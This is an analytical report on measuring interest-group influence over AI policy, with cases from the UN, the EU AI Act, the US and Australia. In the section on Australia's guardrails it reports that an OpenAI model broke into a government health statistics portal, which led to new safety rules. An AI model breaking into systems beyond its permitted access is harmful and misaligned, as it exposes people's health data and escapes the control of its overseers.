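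Stakeholders had the most success with ideas for institutions and with aims that no government would openly oppose, and the least with demands that would oblige a particular government to stop doing something. The coalitions' request for a list of prohibited uses built on an existing principle. In March 2024 the General Assembly had agreed without a vote to call on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and the coalitions reminded the co-chairs of this. Naming mass surveillance as an example would have turned the principle into a criticism of specific states.

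The coalitions also had to compromise with one another. The Global Digital Rights Coalition had asked the UN to concentrate on present harms, but it was one of the five coalitions behind the joint report, whose red lines included AI that helps people make biological or nuclear weapons.

Governments brought new demands to the General Assembly that September. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported calls to slow the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", since a country without powerful models could lose its chance to build them.

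The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs will work towards common understandings on priority areas. This will be harder than writing the 2026 summary, because governments will have to agree to the text, which they did not have to do for the summary. Groups that want the text to include a ban on social scoring have until the meeting to find a government willing to propose one.

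## Who ends up with the influence?

When a group's idea appears in a UN summary or a national law, the group may have persuaded the drafters, or it may have asked for something the drafters already wanted. To find out, a researcher has to estimate what the text would have contained if the group had said nothing, which nobody can observe.

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. Groups can lobby officials, campaign to change public opinion, or help choose who holds office. A large company may not need to do any of this, because officials know it can invest elsewhere. Opposing groups also counteract each other, so a company that only prevented a stricter rule may appear to have achieved nothing. A group that shaped the first draft may have no reason to lobby later.

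### How researchers measure influence

Political scientists often measure influence by preference attainment, which is how close the outcome is to what a group asked for. Vannoni (2026), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, writes that the field has recently converged on this method. It picks up the effects of both secret and public lobbying, and researchers can apply it to many issues at once, but the result depends on the starting point.

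Suppose the law requires AI developers to disclose nothing about their training data, and call that 0 on a disclosure scale from 0 to 10. Developers want to keep it that way. Novelists want a full public list, which is 10. The ministry proposes a detailed summary (6), and parliament passes a shorter one (4).

| Question | Developers | Novelists | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far is the new law from what the group wanted? | 4 points | 6 points | Developers |
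| How did the text move after the ministry's proposal? | 2 points closer | 2 points further away | Developers |
| How did the law move compared with the old one? | 4 points further away | 4 points closer | Novelists |

*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014), a study of EU lobbying, found that assessments of success depend on whether researchers consider the "reversion point", roughly the rule that applies if nothing new passes. Judgments of the British copyright decision also depend on the comparison. Creators did well compared with the exception ministers had preferred, but badly compared with the stronger law most respondents had chosen.

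Preference attainment also assumes that researchers know what each group really wanted. A group may ask for 10 hoping to get 5. A company that wins four of its 20 demands looks weak, even if those were the only four it cared about.

One version of the method compares every pair of groups and gives a point to the one whose position was closer to the decision. Ten groups need 45 comparisons, but the 755 organisations that replied about the Action Plan would need 284,635 on each issue. This version also tends to underrate the influence of groups with extreme demands, which can move a text a long way and still be far from the final version. Dür suspects this is why one study gave the United States much less influence than the EU or Japan over the 1992 climate convention.

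Other researchers look for a group's own wording in the outcome document. In 2013 a project called LobbyPlag showed that members of the European Parliament had copied amendments to the EU's data protection law from papers by companies such as Amazon and eBay. An unusual phrase that appears in the outcome document and in only one submission is good evidence of influence. Shared topics, which Karakanta and colleagues compared for the Action Plan, are much weaker evidence. Searching for copied wording also misses deletions that a company secured, since they add no text to the document.

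Counting meetings measures access to officials, which can understate or overstate influence. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where the Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react and writes its proposals accordingly. The lobbies may then need few meetings because they are powerful. Other groups lobby hard on hopeless causes to attract members or keep existing ones happy.

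Process tracing, which follows a demand step by step through drafts, letters and interviews, is the best way to find out what happened in a single case, because a researcher can check whether a clause disappeared before or after a meeting. But the researcher may mistake a gap in the records for evidence that nothing happened. Interviews don't always fill the gap, since lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate or hide their success and officials like to deny that anyone swayed them.

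Researchers also disagree about what counts as influence. Dür describes a case in which an association of oil companies opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills, and the EU did not create one. The researcher who studied the case still judged the association not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions.

A survey is simpler, but it measures reputation for influence. When Dür and a colleague asked about EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained about the other's influence. Dür recommends combining methods where possible, because process tracing probably underestimates influence and preference attainment probably overestimates it.

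### When does a match show capture?

Critics often go further and say that an industry has captured its regulator. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, writes in a ProMarket essay that capture occurs when policymakers consistently direct regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. Capture can be weak or strong, and Carpenter says there is no settled way to measure it.

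Carpenter and Moss (2013) object in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that few studies show more than a correlation between an agency's decisions and the industry's wishes. Officials may have been representing the industry as one legitimate interest among several, or they may have had good reason to give weight to some feature of the firms. The industry and the public may also want the same thing. For example, more electricity for data centres suits AI companies, but a government could want it for jobs or defence even if no company encouraged it.

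Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, compare such evidence to neighbours having seen a father and son argue bitterly days before the father was murdered. The argument makes the son a suspect but isn't enough to convict him. Carpenter and Moss are equally wary of lobbyists' own words. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president by letter that the federal commission supervising the railroads would increasingly take the railroads' view. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Olney was only making a prediction.

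Carpenter suggests judging capture by whether officials departed from what the legislature intended. For AI, this test works better in Europe than in the United States. Members of the European Parliament who objected to the Code of Practice could point to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Congress had passed no comparable law on AI, so nobody could test the Action Plan this way.

Yackee (2022) argues in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* that people who lose out in a regulatory decision are quicker to see capture. The paper uses data on 41 regulations and guidance documents of the US Food and Drug Administration. Coglianese adds in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that whether people see capture depends on their definitions, their values and their assumptions about what would otherwise have happened.

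### Did three governments act on what they heard?

Aaronson and Moreno asked a simpler question, whether governments could show they had used the replies. They compared NTIA's consultation on open-weight models with consultations in Colombia and Australia, and concluded that none of the three governments had really changed its policies in response.

| | Colombia | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
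| Subject | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Open-weight models | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for replies | 29 Jan–6 Feb 2024 | 20 Feb–27 March 2024 | 1 June–4 Aug 2023 |
| Replies | 73 | 326 | 510 |
| Largest group | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (74%) | Individuals (36% of the 447 published) |
| Government's text | 12 Feb 2024 | July 2024 | Interim response, 17 Jan 2024 |

Colombia's science ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry announced the consultation on social media only five days before it closed, and published the final roadmap six days after it closed. Officials told Aaronson and Moreno that a technical team had carefully analysed the replies and included the relevant contributions. But the ministry kept the draft's structure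 and content in the final text and did not highlight any changes.

The ministry could have read all 73 forms in six days, but it could hardly have rethought a national roadmap in that time. It had already consulted academics and industry leaders, who probably had a better chance to influence the text than anyone who filled in the form.

Australia made more effort. Ministers held three roundtables, and officials ran eight more and an online town hall with 345 participants. The consultation coincided with a royal commission's report on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government unlawfully used automated tools to reclaim welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno think this scandal may have made people more willing to take part. In its interim response, the government set out what it had heard and linked some decisions to suggestions from, among others, the software company Salesforce, the Insurance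 Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. One decision was to set up a temporary expert group on AI guardrails, which worked until September 2024.

Aaronson and Moreno judge Australia too harshly, since they themselves report that officials created the expert group because respondents had asked for specialist oversight. Their test works well for accountability but poorly for influence, because a ministry can change its mind in response to a letter without saying so, or thank respondents and change nothing.

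### What became of Australia's guardrails

The expert group's subject soon became government policy. In September 2024 the government issued voluntary guardrails and proposed ten mandatory ones for "high-risk" AI, including testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions. The law firm Piper Alderman's briefing *Australia now has a national AI plan* describes the mandatory guardrails as a promise. Respondents who had asked for binding rules in 2023 appeared likely to get them.

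The Australian government abandoned its mandatory guardrails when it released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall called this "a major reversal" (*Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, 2025). The government wanted to attract investment in data centres and would rely on existing laws (Jose, *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules*, 2025). It also promised an AI Safety Institute and said in the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if the country needed more regulation.

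Companies that opposed new rules got what they wanted, but lobbying is only one possible reason. Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed the guardrails, lost his post in May 2025. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails. In the plan, the government also ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which was a defeat for AI developers.

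In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a government health statistics portal. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed an inbox that staff checked once a day. Within weeks ministers were considering compulsory reporting of such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026).

The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator, compulsory reporting and independent evaluation of the most powerful models. The regulator will be able to impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies, including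 one to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model's harmful conduct. It has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

The breach was probably not the only cause. Ministers had already planned a "digital duty of care", which would make AI companies responsible for building in safety, according to a list of priorities from the Australian Attorney-General's Department. But in December, compulsory rules specifically for AI had seemed to have been abandoned.

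The new measures also differ in scope from the guardrails the government proposed in 2024. Those were designed for AI in high-risk settings such as hiring, whereas most of the 2026 announcement concerns powerful models and security breaches. Measures on those two subjects do little for a job applicant whom software unfairly rejects.

A researcher measuring preference attainment would have concluded that supporters of binding rules won in September 2024, that opponents won in December 2025, and that supporters won again, at least in part, in November 2026. The 510 submissions were the same on all three dates. OpenAI's breach seems to have advanced binding rules more in two months than the submissions had in three years.

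### Lobbying outside the consultation

Companies can also approach officials privately, as developers did while the chairs were writing the Code of Practice. The best-known example from the AI Act concerns OpenAI. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME*, using Commission documents that the magazine had obtained through freedom of information requests, that OpenAI had met Commission officials in June 2022. That September it sent EU officials a seven-page paper, in which it argued that lawmakers should not treat general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 model as high-risk in themselves. OpenAI told *TIME* that policymakers had asked for its views.

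The version of the Act that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat such systems as inherently high-risk, but placed separate duties on the developers of foundation models. *TIME* therefore established what OpenAI asked for, when it asked, and that lawmakers ended up close to its position. However, Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, and nobody has shown whose argument persuaded lawmakers. The documents have the same limits as Olney's letter, though they are better evidence because a specific request came before a specific change.

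To measure access more broadly, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held with outsiders in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. With LobbyControl, it later counted 146 meetings between large technology companies and senior Commission staff in the first half of 2025, an average of more than one per working day. The two groups estimate that the industry spends €151 million a year on EU lobbying, a third more than in 2023.

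Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group with a settled view. Its *Commission CON-sultations*, from about a decade ago, argued that the Commission used "consultation" to give big business earlier and more frequent access. The group's counts rest on official records, so its view doesn't make them wrong. But in January 2025 the Commission began publishing the meetings of many more of its managers, so part of any increase in the counts since then may come from better records.

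Lobbying has also grown in Washington. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, counted 648 companies that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. These figures show that companies have far more contact with officials than anyone else does, but not what the companies asked for or how often their requests contradicted each other.

Companies may have a more lasting advantage in technical standards, because a developer that follows an approved European standard is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the 143 members of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI worked for companies or consultancies, and that about 9% came from civil society.

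National standards bodies, rather than committee members, vote on the final texts, and the Commission decides whether a standard gives companies the legal benefit. Companies also employ many of the people who know how to test an AI system. Still, whoever writes the first draft chooses the text that others must then object to, and the Act leaves the committee a lot to decide by using phrases such as "appropriate" accuracy.

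Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies shape American policy.

| Channel of influence | Experts who raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| The media | 7 |

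The experts worried most that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals over others. The study is useful for deciding where to look for such influence, but its counts measure expert opinion. Dür warns that expert judgments can make widely accepted beliefs, such as the power of big companies, look like findings.

Later work looks at influence through information. Tran and colleagues cite research arguing that AI companies fund academic research, sponsor academic events and control scarce data and computing power, much as tobacco and fossil fuel companies once shaped the science about their products. They also cite Yew and Judge, who show that technical claims about AI safety can steer officials towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this kind of influence in public comments.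 This is consistent with the other research, since a company that has shaped what scientists study has less need to cite its own papers.

### Does the AI Act resemble the submissions?

In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) tested whether the demands that Europeans sent the Commission in 2020 survived in the Act adopted in 2024. Lake kept 326 of the 440 position papers on the White Paper. Software then applied hand-written rules to find sentences that expressed a belief about policy, on average about 9% of each paper, and sorted them by theme. Lake grouped papers with a similar mix of themes into six "coalitions", although their members had not necessarily worked together.

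The coalitions only partly separated industry from its critics. Companies and business associations sent about 70% of the papers in the industry-oriented group, but companies were also prominent in the largest group, which mainly discussed standards, certification and oversight. About one in seven papers in the rights-oriented group came from business.

Lake used cosine similarity to compare a coalition with a text. Each text becomes a list of numbers showing the weight of each theme in it, and two texts score 1 if their themes have the same relative weights.

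similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A and B are the two lists, A · B is the sum of their products theme by theme, and |A| and |B| are their lengths as vectors. Lake calculated how each coalition's score changed between the White Paper and the Act. Similarity fell least for the groups concerned with governance, more for the rights-oriented group, and most for the innovation and industry groups.

Lake concludes that demands have more influence when they can be written as law. Officials can easily write a requirement to keep records into a regulation, but not a vision of European competitiveness or a society that trusts AI. This is plausible, and useful to anyone writing a submission.

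But the method measures themes rather than positions, so the result does not show that industry lost. Suppose a company and a charity each devote 90% of their sentences to record-keeping and 10% to innovation, but the company wants to abolish the duty to keep records and the charity wants to extend it. If the Act has the same proportions, both get the maximum score of 1.

The White Paper was also a discussion document, and almost any law will contain more than that about procedures and less about growth. Lake acknowledges this difference and compares proportions instead of length, but that does not remove it. The thesis also reports changes in similarity, so the industry group could have lost the most similarity and still ended up closer to the Act than another group.

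Lake says in the thesis that a match is not proof of influence and that only process tracing could establish the cause. Lake is less careful in claiming that the pattern was already present in the Commission's 2021 proposal, because the analysis covers only the White Paper and the final Act.

### When companies lose

Some broader research contradicts the view that industry dominates. In *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) argue that business is less successful overall than citizen groups in EU lawmaking, though it can protect its interests when few groups are in conflict. Dür's earlier review describes an American project on 98 policy issues in which business was only slightly more successful than others and money only weakly predicted success.

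Early studies of American agencies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence through comments, but later studies with more data found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, did. Love found that agencies often cite such commenters and then reject their demands, which complicates both results.

The record on AI is mixed too. Developers failed to get a new copyright exception in Britain or Australia, and they could not keep outside testing voluntary in the Code of Practice. Campaigners kept the duty to register exempted systems when the EU revised the Act. But industry won on checks of third-party datasets in the Code, which mattered as much to rights holders as the exception did to British musicians, so the amount of conflict can't by itself explain the different outcomes. British musicians could take their case to newspapers and the House of Lords,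 whereas rights holders argued with a few drafters over a measure that most people had never heard of.

Counting "industry" as one side is also misleading. The White House's support for open-weight models suited IBM and Meta but not Anthropic, so a study that recorded it as a win for technology companies would be only partly right. But rival companies often agree on other issues. Google and Microsoft, for example, made an identically worded request about the Code's list of risks.

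Civil society's wins are also often less secure than they look, because companies may decide how to apply the wording, as they can under NIST's risk framework. If a charity gets a sentence about human rights into the text, researchers who measure preference attainment count it as a success when the text is published, and few return years later to check whether anyone followed it.

Influence is hardest to judge when officials already agreed with the side that won, as they did on much of the Action Plan. Dür points out that the winners may still have had influence. If a group helped put like-minded people in office, a researcher who compares officials' positions before and after the lobbying will find no change and miss the group's main success.

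Better evidence of influence would be something companies obtained that officials seemed reluctant to grant. The AI Safety Institute is a possible example. The Trump administration kept it, as Anthropic had wanted, but renamed it, despite the vice president's scorn for worries about safety. Even so, officials worried about Chinese models or cyberattacks could have wanted the institute's security tests even if they had read no submissions.
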